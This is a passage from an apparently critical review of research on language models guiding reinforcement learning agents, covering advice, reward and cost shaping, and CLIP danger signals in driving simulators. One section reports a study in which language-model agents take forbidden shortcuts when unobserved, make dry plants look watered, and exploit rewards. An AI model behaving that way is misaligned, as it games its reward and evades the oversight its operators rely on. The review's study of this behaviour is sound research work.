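This advice does little harm as a *hint*. An untrained agent has no reason to follow it. If the agent ever reaches the goal, it will have fetched the key first, and PPO will make those actions more likely despite the hint. The agent can see whether it is carrying the key, so it can learn to follow the hint only when it has the key. But the hint doesn't help the agent find the key, so the first success still depends on luck.

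A *fading teacher* can do more damage. While λ is high, the agent learns to walk to the door and stay there. It earns no reward, so nothing in the PPO loss counteracts the imitation. Suppose picking up the key takes five particular moves in a row. An agent choosing at random among five actions makes them with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If imitation has cut the probability of each move to 2%, the chance is 0.02⁵, or about 1 in 300 million. The agent therefore still hardly ever explores when λ reaches zero. A bonus for acting randomly would slowly undo this.

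A *forced action* that sends the agent straight toward the goal before it has the key makes success impossible while the forcing lasts, because the agent keeps arriving at a locked door. If lava lies on the straight path, the agent dies there every time. With SAC, it still learns correctly that this route earns no reward, and it can explore normally once the guidance ends. GuidedSAC's proof doesn't cover this case. Its third step fails because, before getting the key, the untrained agent has a small chance of reaching the goal by its own actions and no chance under the forced ones. An advisor that receives the recordings might detect the locked door and change its advice, which a fixed teacher cannot do.

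*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) tests nearly the same mistake. It gives agents a head start using three handwritten advice policies, which imitate the range of quality the researchers had seen from language models. The bad policy never checked what the agent was carrying, so it might try the door before fetching the key. On two simple tasks, one of which involved unlocking a door, agents with bad advice reached about the same return as the others within a million steps. Bad advice mostly slowed them early on, probably because the tasks were small enough to solve without help. On a harder task, advice from real language models also sent agents in loops or back and forth between the same actions.

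### Q-shaping and the 253.80% gain

Advice can also take the form of numbers. In Q-shaping, which Wu (2024), in *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, proposed, GPT-4o writes code that lists states, actions and a rough value for each pair. Useful actions get positive values and unhelpful ones get zero or less. After 5,000 steps of exploration, the system fits the agent's value network to these numbers by minimising

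E[ (Q_i − q(s_i, a_i))² ]

where Q_i is GPT-4o's value and q is the network's. It also moves the policy directly towards the good actions and away from the bad ones. Ordinary learning then takes over.

The idea resembles Wiewiora's result that potential-based shaping amounts to an initial estimate of value, but here the estimate covers actions as well as states. Because the reward never changes, further experience can correct a bad estimate. Wu proves that the values converge to the optimal ones for the recorded data. This guarantee is limited because a low estimate can lead the agent to avoid a good action, so it may never record what that action leads to.

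The abstract reports that Q-shaping improved on reward shaping by language models by 253.80%. This figure is the average of its gains over the better of two baselines, Eureka and Text2Reward, on four simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World: 38.68% on closing a door, 406.04% on opening a drawer, 389.77% on closing a window and 180.70% on sweeping an object into a hole. The figure measures peak performance, although the abstract presents it alongside claims about sample efficiency.

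The comparison put the baselines at a disadvantage. Wu ran Eureka for only one round of 16 reward functions because more would have taken too long, but Eureka depends on revising its reward functions over repeated rounds. Performance also appears to mean return on the benchmark's own reward. The Q-shaping agents trained on that reward, while the others trained on replacements written by a language model. An agent trained on a replacement could therefore close the window every time and still score badly. Comparing success rates would have been more informative.

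The paper's other main result is a 16.87% gain over the best of four standard algorithms, averaged over 20 tasks and measured by the number of steps an agent needs to reach 80% of peak performance. The Q-shaping runs started with 20 agents per task and dropped the weaker ten after early exploration, so the Q-shaping average covers only the remaining ten. On the four Meta-World tasks, this selection alone reduced the steps needed by 4% to 41%, or about 17% on average, so it could account for much of the 16.87% gain. The shaping itself clearly helped on those four tasks, though. The underlying algorithm alone failed to solve three of them within a million steps, while agents with shaping succeeded on all four even without selection.

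### Remembering advice

Nourzad and Joe-Wong store advice so that the agent can reuse it. Before training, a language model supplies subgoals and partial routes, which go into a memory graph together with the agent's own successful attempts. The system compares each new step with this memory and gives it a utility U, which is high when the agent acts as it did in a successful attempt with similar goals. The utility then adjusts the *advantage* A, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's average from that state:

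Ã = A + ξU

The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1. Early in training, A is close to zero because the agent has seen almost no reward, so U guides the policy.

On Frozen Lake, the method learned faster than plain PPO, which eventually caught up. On DoorKey, it earned nearly twice the return of a method that learns separate skills from a language model's suggestions. Its success rate on new layouts was 95.3%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 97.0% achieved by LLM4Teach, a method that needs the language model throughout training. Nourzad and Joe-Wong describe the experiments as preliminary and do not name the language model or report the number of training runs.

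They argue that PPO's convergence guarantees survive because the utility U becomes negligible as the advantage A becomes more reliable. I doubt this happens by itself. For an agent that already acts optimally, the best action has an advantage of zero. If a slightly worse action has an advantage of −0.05 and a utility of 0.1, then with ξ = 1 its adjusted advantage is +0.05, and the policy moves towards the worse action. The weight ξ therefore has to shrink, and *MIRA* (2026), which uses the same kind of memory graph, bases its convergence claim on reducing the influence of the advice as the policy improves.

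### Goals that rule out actions

ELLM rewarded the agent for reaching goals that a language model suggested. In Qi, Wei and colleagues' *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the goals also limit which actions the agent can take. DeepSeek-R1 writes a program that reads the state of the game and returns a weighted list of goals. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, identifies the actions relevant to each goal, and a mask blocks the rest. The mask is fully relaxed at the start of training, is strict 40% of the way through, and is off for the last fifth.

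The researchers tested the system, SGRL, on Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, with five seeds. The score combines success rates on 22 achievements, and an agent needs to do reasonably well on many of them to score highly.

| Method | Score after 5 million steps | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8% | 1,850 |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5% | 30 |
| ELLM | 28.4% | 90 |
| PPO | 24.8% | 13,530 |

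AdaRefiner is another method in which a language model suggests goals. SGRL collected a diamond, the hardest achievement, after about 3.7 million steps, and none of the other methods did so within 5 million.

The comparison gives every method the same number of steps, but SGRL's steps take longer than PPO's. SGRL needs about 45 minutes for 5 million steps, and PPO could take more than 36 million in that time. SGRL is therefore the better choice when the agent can practice for only a limited number of steps, but its advantage in a fast simulator is less certain. The comparison with ELLM and AdaRefiner also has a limitation, because Qi and colleagues let those two methods query DeepSeek-V3 only once every 200 steps to save time and money.

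In an ablation, SGRL scored 43.9% after 10 million steps, compared with 40.0% without a mask and 38.5% with a permanently strict mask. The strict version had done well early on. Qi and colleagues suggest that it settled on worse policies because it relied too much on the language model.

### Choosing how to grasp

A plan for a robot arm can make sense in words and still be physically impossible. Luijkx, Ma and colleagues (2025) address this in *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* by asking GPT-4o for alternatives. GPT-4o breaks an instruction into picking and moving steps (the task level) and lists ways to handle an object, such as gripping a box from the top or the side (the *affordance* level). A simple hand-written controller moves the arm towards the chosen option, and the agent learns a correction to add to each movement.

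The agent picks option i with probability proportional to

e^(βV(s, g_i)) × c_i

where V is its estimate of the return from that option, β sets how strongly the estimate counts, and c_i shrinks each time the agent tries the option. With β = 5, an option worth 0.8 is initially about 12 times as likely as one worth 0.3. If c for the better option then falls to a quarter, the ratio drops to about 3, so the agent keeps testing the alternative.

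One task was to put an open box in a cupboard without tilting it. GPT-4o didn't know about the tilting rule and proposed four combinations of grip and placement. After about 50,000 steps, the agents had identified the best one, which was to grip the box from the side and place it upright.

The tests covered six simulated tasks with three seeds each. On the three tasks with baselines, the method usually learned faster than both Text2Reward and RLPD, an algorithm that had 25 good demonstrations to learn from. The exception was inserting a peg, where the PPO version fell behind RLPD. It is hard to tell how much GPT-4o contributed, because the method also had a hand-written controller and a reward for approaching each target. Giving the same system targets chosen by a person would help separate these effects.

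### How often to ask

| Method | When the system queries a language model |
|---|---|
| Hints | Every 5 or 10 steps |
| GuidedSAC | Once per window, typically 1,000 or 2,000 steps |
| Q-shaping | Once, near the start of training |
| Memory graph | Before training, then when memory has been no use for several episodes |
| SGRL | Every 2 million steps to update goals, and once for each new goal's mask |
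| Task and affordance plans | Only before training |

Asking the model for a hint every five steps takes a million queries over a training run of 5 million steps, and Jain and Grossmann call this cost prohibitive for large runs. GuidedSAC's humanoid needed at most about 900 consultations, but only because a written controller acted between them. Ma, Pu and colleagues acknowledge that such controllers work poorly with camera images and with robots that have many joints. On MountainCar, they also found that guidance worked best when it began early and lasted a moderate time. Other data swamped guidance that was too short, while guidance that lasted too long kept the agent from finding a better strategy.

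*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a system that asks for advice only when a cautious estimate of the reply's value justifies the query. The agent's uncertainty is not enough to decide this, because an unfamiliar state needs no advice if every plausible estimate favours the same action, while a familiar one may need it if a small change in the estimates would change the choice. The system decides separately whether to carry out the suggested action, since a reply can be informative even when the action it recommends is unsafe.

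## Experiments on avoiding failure states

Researchers have also used language models to teach agents about dangers that the reward leaves out. *LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Island Navigation, one of the AI Safety Gridworlds, where a robot has to reach a goal on a small island without entering the surrounding water. The reward doesn't penalize entering the water, so it gives the agent no sign that water is a failure state.

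Choi and colleagues first told GPT-3 that the robot is not waterproof and gave it three examples, in which entering a blank square was neutral, a square with a pit was bad, and a square with money was good. GPT-3 then rated a move to a square that was in the water, close to it, neither close nor far, or far away. The researchers counted "good" as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "bad" as −1, and averaged these values, weighted by the probability GPT-3 gave each word. The agent received this average as an extra reward of −1 in the water, −0.3 one square away, 0.6 two squares away and 0.95 three squares away.

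The agents trained for 100,000 steps with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, using ten seeds with the extra reward and ten without. With the extra reward, the average number of times an agent entered the water during training fell by 65%, from 8,278 to 2,917, which is still about once every 34 steps. Both kinds of agent learned the best policy, so counting only after training would probably have shown no difference.

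The extra reward gives the agent an early warning, because squares beside the water already carry a penalty. It also reduces the penalty for staying on land. Each step in this gridworld has a penalty of 1, and as with other step penalties, dying early can give the highest total reward to an agent that has not found the goal. With GPT-3's reward added, the net penalty for a step far from the water is only 0.05. The bonus never exceeds the step penalty, so it does not cause reward flooding, but the method does not guarantee this. Choi and colleagues suggest potential-based shaping for anyone worried about ending up with a worse policy, though they did not use it here.

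GPT-3 contributed only four numbers. The simulator supplied the distance to the water, and the prompt named two hazards, water and pits, along with the robot's weakness to water. A designer who knows enough to write that prompt could also write the penalty by hand.

Reward shaping penalises failure, so the agent usually has to make some mistakes before it learns to avoid them. A language model can also predict whether a situation breaks a rule, which provides a cost that the agent can keep under a limit. It can replace an unsafe action, which may prevent the failure, or diagnose failures by studying an agent's behaviour and suggesting changes.

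### Penalties based on moral judgement

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues had earlier used a language model to discourage moral harm in text adventures. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), they annotated 25 games to record an agent's harmful acts separately from its score. A language model trained in everyday moral judgement assessed the agent's possible commands, and the agent became less likely to choose those the model judged wrong. The agents behaved better without making less progress. Because the model applied general moral knowledge, the researchers did not have to list each game's hazards. Assessing actions with a language model is easier in text games than in most environments, since every action is already a short sentence.

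Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, replaced the human observer from Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments with GPT-3.5. Wang's agent has to fetch a key and reach a door in a 10×10 grid. A vase stands on the shortest path and breaks if the agent enters its square.

GPT-3.5 rates the consequence of touching each object from −10 to 10, and the agent receives the rating as a reward. Before it moves, the agent also checks the ratings of objects in the four neighbouring squares. If an object's rating n is negative, the agent avoids moving into that square with probability |n|/10. Breaking a vase has a rating of −3, so the agent avoids the move 30% of the time. This gives much weaker protection than a human who blocks every catastrophic action.

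After training, the agent with GPT-3.5 never broke the vase, while an agent without GPT-3.5 broke it 215 times in 300 test episodes. Wang does not report how many vases the agent broke during training, when an observer matters most. The prompt also stated the consequence of touching each object, such as "breaking a vase", so GPT-3.5 had to judge how bad the outcome was but did not have to predict it. A small handwritten penalty would probably have made the agent take the same detour.

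A second grid shows a problem with adding up ratings. To reach the goal, the agent has to either kill a person, which GPT-3.5 rates at −10, or break ten vases, which it rates at −3 each. The vases come to −30, so an agent that maximises its reward would kill the person. But when GPT-3.5 compared the two outcomes as a whole, it preferred the broken vases. Wang therefore had it compare pairs of past episodes and slightly raised the value of the actions in the one it preferred. By the end of the experiment, the agent had completed ten test episodes in a row without killing anyone. It is hard to tell how much the comparisons helped, because Wang reports that the agent was already taking the vase route in almost every episode when the comparisons began.

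In a third grid, GPT-3.5 rated showering or changing clothes as unacceptable in public but acceptable in private, and the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. Fifteen people gave broadly similar ratings to the events in these experiments, except for eating in public, which some pictured on public transport and others in a restaurant.

### Replacing a trained policy's mistakes

In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) corrected an already trained policy for a simulated cleaning robot with nine possible actions. An attempt ends if the robot collides with something, runs out of energy or cleans a room that is already clean. The researchers kept the environment private so that it would not be in the language model's training data.

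The method has four steps:

1. A program called Storm calculates the exact probability that the policy will lead to a given failure. Like a formal shield, it needs a full model of the environment.
2. The system finds every state in which the policy's action can lead directly to that failure.
3. For each of these states, GPT-4 Turbo receives a description of the environment, the action and its bad result. It explains what went wrong and suggests another action.
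4. The system puts the new actions into the policy, and Storm recalculates the probability of failure.

The baseline replaces each unsafe action with the policy's second choice. The table gives the probability of each failure. GPT-4 Turbo received either a description in plain English or the formal code that defines the environment.

| Failure | Original policy | GPT-4 Turbo, English | GPT-4 Turbo, formal code | Second choice |
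|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 60.3% | 40.6% | 42.2% | 66.0% |
| Charging wrongly | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Idling wrongly | 2.3% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

GPT-4 Turbo did better than the second choice only at saving energy. With the formal code, it more than doubled the probability of idling at the wrong time.

The description of the environment made a large difference. The 40.6% figure comes from a general description that the researchers used for all four failures. A description written specifically for the energy problem lowered the probability to 26.5%, a further reduction of 14 points beyond the 20 that GPT-4 Turbo had achieved with the general description. Without Storm, a user could not have measured this difference exactly and might not have known that the first description was inadequate.

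Gross and Spieker point out that their method can repair only failures that a different action one step earlier would prevent. This may explain why the robot still runs out of energy so often. Once its battery is too low for it to charge in time, changing the last action can't prevent the failure, because the mistake happened earlier.

The probabilities are exact, but they describe one finished policy and do not measure failures during training. The designers had also named every failure in advance, and each prompt described one that the policy could cause. GPT-4 Turbo therefore did not have to detect the danger, because Storm had already found it. With the same model of the environment, a shield could calculate the safest action directly. GPT-4 Turbo mainly adds the explanation, and the researchers judged about three quarters of the 44 explanations they reviewed to be correct.

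### Predicting when an agent breaks a rule

A constrained MDP needs a cost function that detects unsafe events, and writing one for every rule takes expert work. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, let people state the rule in their own words. GPT-3.5 condenses the rule to its essential meaning. As in ELLM, a smaller language model then measures how similar the condensed rule is to a description of the agent's situation. The predicted cost is

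ĉ = 1 if similarity(rule, situation) > T, otherwise 0

where T is a threshold that the researchers set for each environment. If the rule prohibits lava and the agent is standing on lava, the two texts should be similar enough to trigger a cost. The agent learns from these predicted costs with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier.

The experiments took place in a grid with lava, water and grass, and in a simulation where a robot had to reach targets among four kinds of hazard. Each environment had 20 rules. Each rule applied for a whole episode and prohibited one kind of hazard, sometimes indirectly. Over four seeds, the agents learned to obey the rules about as well as agents that trained on the true costs. On some tasks they broke the rules less often, possibly because false alarms had made them more cautious.

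Lou and colleagues improved the predictions by training the smaller model on pairs of rules, labeled by whether both prohibited the same thing. In one grid layout, this raised the share of violations the model detected from 86.6% to 98.0%. About 10% of its alarms were still false. The method needs no record of true violations, but someone has to know which rules mean the same thing, and a program has to describe the agent's situation accurately.

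One layout was full of lava except for a single winding path. During training there, agents averaged 3.2 violations per episode when GPT-3.5 condensed the rules and 6.8 when it did not. Stepping on lava did not end an episode in this version, so an agent could break the rule repeatedly. Even 3.2 violations per episode would be far too many for a robot that lava could destroy.

Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule worked less well than the similarity test, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Both models are now several generations old, so current ones might do better. Either way, the prediction concerns the agent's present situation, so it can detect that the agent is on lava but cannot warn that the agent's next move will take it there, unless the description of the situation includes that information.

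### Writing a cost function when the data contain no accidents

An agent can avoid causing accidents during training if it learns only from recorded data. But careful data collection creates another problem. If an operator stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle, the recording ends in a state that looks safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle a moment later. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states infeasible. They are a kind of dead end, and the researchers define them through the value

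V(s) = min_π max_t h(s_t)

Here h is positive in an unsafe state and zero or negative in a safe one. The maximum is the value of h at the most dangerous moment of an attempt that starts in state s, and the minimum is that value under the safest possible policy. If V(s) is above zero, even the safest policy ends in failure.

The PROCO method needs examples of unsafe states to estimate V. It trains a model of the robot's movements on the recorded data and uses that model to simulate what would happen next. A language model writes the code that labels which recorded and simulated states are unsafe.

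In one task, the prompt for o4-mini, an OpenAI model, defined coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar as unsafe. The first version of the code used 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 metres for pillars, and labelled 2% of the safe data as unsafe. The researchers wanted between 10% and 30%, to leave a wide safety margin. After automatic feedback, o4-mini raised the distances to 0.6 and 0.75 metres, which labelled 40% as unsafe. The third version used 0.45 and 0.6 metres, and the system's check accepted it as a compromise.

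The margin helps because the simulation predicts only one step ahead, to keep errors from building up. A robot heading for a hazard may be several steps from it but only one step from the wider danger zone.

The code also has to recognise 100 recorded unsafe states. For a walking robot with a speed limit of 2.3415, o4-mini first set a margin of 5%, and its code missed two of the states. With a margin of 10% the code missed one, so o4-mini raised the margin to 15%. The code had followed the written rule from the start, but it missed unsafe states because the sensors reported the robot's speed at the end of each step, which could be lower than its speed during the step.

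Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested the trained policies on 17 simulated tasks, with three seeds and 20 episodes for each result. The table gives averages without and with PROCO.

| Algorithm | Normalised cost | Tasks classed as safe | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
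| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

The paper claims safety improvements of over 400%. That figure appears to be the drop in normalised cost multiplied by 100. As percentages of the original cost, the reductions are 79%, 86% and 94%, and they came with a loss of at least half the reward. A task counts as safe if its normalised cost is 1 or less, which seems to allow about ten units of cost per episode, even though the stated aim is zero.

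The comparison also favours PROCO. The original algorithms learned from data with no unsafe states and had no other information about what was unsafe, while PROCO had a written rule and 100 unsafe examples. A better baseline would be a hand-written cost function based on the same rule. In both worked examples, the designers had already named every hazard and given at least one exact limit, so the language model's main task was to choose a margin. Feedback mattered a lot for that choice. With FISOR, the average cost fell from 1.45 with the first version of the code to 0.60 when the system allowed up to ten revisions.

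Xue and colleagues deleted the unsafe steps from an existing dataset. The agent avoided accidents while it learned, but accidents had occurred when the original data was collected.

### Learning from past failures

Auto MC-Reward, a system for the game Minecraft, uses the agent's failures to improve its reward function. A language model writes the reward code, checks it for errors and later examines records of failed attempts. If the agent keeps dying in lava, the model can identify the cause and add a penalty for going near it. Designers don't have to anticipate every hazard this way, although a language model trained on text about Minecraft can already predict what lava does. The agent has to die during training before the system can diagnose the cause, so the approach suits a game much better than an expensive robot. The record must also contain the cause. If the agent dropped an essential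 tool a thousand steps before it got stuck, a record of the last few moments would be little help in finding the problem.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) presents a method for finding an agent's failures before they happen in use. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, if the goal is always in the top right corner of a maze during training, an agent may learn to go to that corner and ignore the goal when it is elsewhere. A language model analyses the agent's policy and identifies situations where it is likely to fail. The agent then acts in those situations, the language model evaluates its behaviour, and a reward based on these evaluations guides further training.

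The experiment measured whether agents in a maze pursued the intended goal. It did not count dangerous events, since going to the wrong corner is harmless. The same approach could still reveal dangerous behavior in a simulator before anyone deploys the policy, provided the language model proposes the right situation to test.

### Language models as agents in the same gridworlds

In all of these studies, an agent separate from the language model chooses the actions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) instead puts language models in control of the agent in the AI Safety Gridworlds, including Island Navigation. The prompt contained the grid in text characters, the symbol for the agent and the four possible moves. It did not name any hazards or explain the goal.

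The table compares the observed reward with the hidden safety score in three of these gridworlds, for two of the four models and without any training on the task. Each average covers 100 episodes from five seeds.

| Gridworld | What the hidden score penalises | GPT-5-mini: reward / safety | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: reward / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
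| Sokoban | Pushing a box where nobody can move it back | 41.2 / 34.8 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Tomato Watering | Making dry plants look watered | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

Çağatan and Zhao do not treat the difference in Sokoban as large. But the penalty is 5 for a box against a wall and 10 for one in a corner, so Qwen3-235B-Thinking's average penalty of 9.5 means it left the box in a corner in at least 90% of episodes.

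The paper describes these results as reward hacking. That term seems too strong for models that weren't trained on the task, because their prompts did not include the reward. A model that takes a shortcut to the goal may have no reason to think the shortcut is forbidden. The researchers tested this in Boat Race, where an agent can collect reward by moving back and forth instead of completing laps. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its safety score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without being told. The instruction closed about half of the gap between the two models, so missing information explains much of the problem but not all of it.

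Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In the Boat Race environment, the 7-billion and 14-billion versions learned to move back and forth, which raised their reward to about 22 but left their safety score near zero. In the Absent Supervisor environment, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer record of past moves did not solve the problem.

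In Island Navigation, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. They seem to have treated it as the goal, since both end the episode. The reward then reinforced the mistake, because an episode that ends in the water after three steps scores −3, while one that wanders for the full 50 steps scores −50. The untrained models scored about −2 to −8 on average, which suggests that they were already ending many episodes this way. Only one of the three training runs with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal reliably.

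### Recognising a danger and avoiding it

The four larger models had no such trouble with the water in Island Navigation, scoring between 43.7 and 46.0, close to the maximum, although nobody had told them that water was dangerous. They did much worse in Distributional Shift, a gridworld where the position of the lava changes. GPT-5-mini averaged −34.1 there, against a maximum of about 40.

GPT-5-mini failed one episode even though it recognised the danger. It identified the lava and planned a route around it, but then miscounted the columns, wrongly concluded that it had passed the last lava square, and moved up into the lava.

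A model can also get a good safety score without understanding the situation. In a gridworld that tests whether an agent will accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, one of the highest results. It mistook the square that triggers the off switch for an object to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it had picked the object up. Its score therefore gives little assurance about how it would act if it learned what the square did.

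Avoiding a hazard takes at least three kinds of knowledge: what is dangerous, where it is, and which actions lead to it. In most of the experiments with a separate agent, the language model had to supply only the first, and often the prompt had already revealed it. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the simulator measured the distance to the water. Wang specified what would happen in each square, and Storm found the actions that led to failure. GPT-5-mini had to work out all of this from the grid, and its fatal mistake was about the hazard's location.

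Training can make up for poor spatial judgement. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 models of every size did well in Distributional Shift, where the much larger untrained models had failed. Falling into lava reduced the reward by about 50 points, so the models learned to avoid it. Island Navigation had no such penalty for entering water, and most of the models learned to walk into it under the same kind of training.

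## Driving simulators and warning of a crash

Lou and colleagues' predicted costs could detect that an agent was standing on lava, but not that its next step would take it there. This limit matters more for a car at speed, because it is too late to brake at the moment of contact. Driving simulators usually record a cost only when a collision happens. An agent can still learn to avoid crashes, but only after it has crashed and its estimates of future cost have gradually spread back to the moments before impact.

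A vision-language model might give an earlier signal. It can compare each frame with a sentence such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle", and the match should improve as the danger grows. Nobody would have to program what an imminent crash looks like. The same two researchers tested this idea in two papers in 2026, and the second contradicts most of the first.

### How the score enters training

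In *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. They wrote four sentences describing safe driving and four describing danger. For each group, they averaged the frame's similarity to the sentences and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1, which gave a safety score s⁺ and a danger score s⁻.

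The safety score adds a bonus to the task's reward r at every step:

r′ = r + 0.1 × κ × s⁺

Here κ is a confidence weight between 0 and 1, which is meant to be high when the frame clearly matches one group of sentences better than the other. The danger score enters the update of the Lagrange multiplier, the price that a constrained MDP puts on cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d) + η(s̄⁻ − 0.5))

The first two terms are the usual ones, with a cost budget d of 25 per episode. The new term contains s̄⁻, the average danger score over a round of training, and a weight η of 0.01. If the agent keeps getting into situations that look dangerous, the penalty on cost should rise before many collisions happen.

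CLIP is needed only during training. The policy itself acts on measurements such as speed and distance and never receives the picture.

### The claim that the score rises first

The June paper plotted one drive in FormulaOne, a simulated racing task with barriers on the track. In that drive, the danger score rose several steps before the collision cost did. The paper also reported that the multiplier rose faster with the new term than without it.

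The main evidence of a benefit came from MetaDrive, a driving simulator with Easy, Medium and Hard settings that differ in traffic density and map size. A crash does not end the episode, so cost can build up. Tetteh and Fleming called an episode catastrophic if its total cost exceeded 100, four times the budget. On Medium, the catastrophe rate fell from 41% for PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier to 26% with CLIP, over five seeds and 20 test episodes per seed. They found no benefit on Easy or Hard. Their explanation was that merging traffic on Medium gives several frames of warning, while the sparse traffic on Easy gives little. They attributed the lack of benefit on Hard mainly to unstable multipliers.

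### No warning in the frames before contact

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (September 2026) checked whether the score rises before a contact. They recorded 180 FormulaOne episodes from an agent trained with CLIP and 180 from one trained without it. They then compared the steps shortly before a contact with other steps, using windows of 1 to 40 steps, or up to 1.6 seconds at 25 steps per second.

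The measure was the probability that a step before a contact scores higher than a step with no contact coming. A useless signal gives 0.5 and a perfect warning gives 1. Across both agents, all windows and four CLIP signals, the results ranged from 0.149 to 0.497, so scores tended to be lower before contact. The number of steps since the start of the episode, which contains no visual information, did better, at 0.512 to 0.614.

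A score that reliably falls before a crash could also serve as a warning, with its sign reversed. But Tetteh and Fleming decided in advance to count the confidence weight as a warning only if, adjusted for differences between episodes, it reached 0.60 over a window of 20 or 40 steps. The reversed weight reached at most 0.581 over those windows. It reached 0.629 over a shorter window, but that would give at most 0.4 seconds of warning.

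CLIP did somewhat better at recognising contact in progress. The June paper reported values of 0.82 and 0.78 for the confidence weight on two FormulaOne levels as evidence that the weight predicts danger. The September paper gives the same values but explains that they are for contact at the current step, and that the weight was tuned on the frames used to test it.

A model that can recognise a crash only once it is happening could warn of one earlier if it were shown predicted frames. VLM-SAFE, a 2025 method for learning to drive from recorded data, applies a vision-language model to futures generated by a learned model of the world. The warning would then depend on how accurate the predictions are.

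The September test covers only FormulaOne. Tetteh and Fleming did not measure warning time on MetaDrive, where the traffic and camera view are different.

### Why the multiplier hardly moved

Even a perfect warning signal would have been wasted in the multiplier update. The update happens once per round of 20,000 steps and uses an average, which is the same whether the danger score rose before the collisions or after them. At best, the new term changes the budget. The multiplier settles when its update is zero, and in the September version, where the new term is added directly to the gap between cost and budget, this happens at

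J_c = d + η(0.5 − s̄⁻)

With an average danger score of 0.624, the budget of 25 becomes 24.9988.

The effect was bound to be tiny. The score lies between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so with a weight of 0.01 the term can never exceed 0.005, while the median gap between cost and budget was 15.2. The score also barely changed over almost 180,000 steps, with an average of 0.626 and a standard deviation of 0.0065. It therefore stayed well above the threshold and always pushed the multiplier up by about the same amount.

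Tetteh and Fleming removed the term and recalculated the recorded updates of 189 training runs. The multiplier changed by at most 0.00036 in any run. Closer inspection also did not confirm the faster rise reported in June, because the difference between the two groups of runs was small and its direction varied from seed to seed.

### Catastrophe rates under a new protocol

The September paper repeated the comparison on MetaDrive and Bullet Safety-Gym, where a car has to reach a goal among puddles and a moving box. The table shows catastrophe rates with and without CLIP.

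| Setting | June | September | 95% interval for the September difference | Training runs per method, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 points | 3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 points | 5 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 points | 10 |
| Bullet | 7.5% → 5.0% | 13.2% → 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 points | 6 |

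The benefit on Medium vanished because the baseline improved. The rate without CLIP fell from 41% to 26% between the two papers, while the rate with CLIP stayed nearly the same. Most of the change on Easy was also in the baseline.

In the earlier evaluation, each policy drove 20 episodes in one simulator that kept some of its state between episodes. The traffic was random, so two policies could face different cars on the same map. In the later evaluation, each policy drove 50 episodes, each with fixed traffic and a fresh simulator. The trained policies also differed, so it is impossible to say which change mattered most.

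Both evaluations used roads from the training pool, although the June paper described its test scenarios as held out. MetaDrive selects a scenario by dividing its number by the size of the training pool and using the remainder. The test numbers started at 10,000. The June paper gives the pool size as 10,000 scenarios, while the September paper gives the earlier pool's size as 100. With either size, the first remainder is 0, which is a scenario in the training pool. The September paper acknowledges this and claims only to measure performance on familiar scenarios.

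Variation between training runs is a further problem. Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of agents on MetaDrive to test a different confidence weight, but the new weight was never switched on, so they accidentally repeated the original experiment, with five seeds per setting. The catastrophe rate on Hard was 27.6% in the repeat and 19.4% in the main set. On the four seeds the sets shared, the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the claimed benefit of 12.2 points.

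Pooling all 15 CLIP runs on Hard gives a rate of 22.1%, which reduces the benefit to 9.5 points. On Easy, pooling gives 28.0%, still twice the baseline's 14.0%. The harm on Easy therefore deserves about as much attention as the benefit on Hard, although three baseline runs are too few to establish that harm.

### What could have helped on Hard

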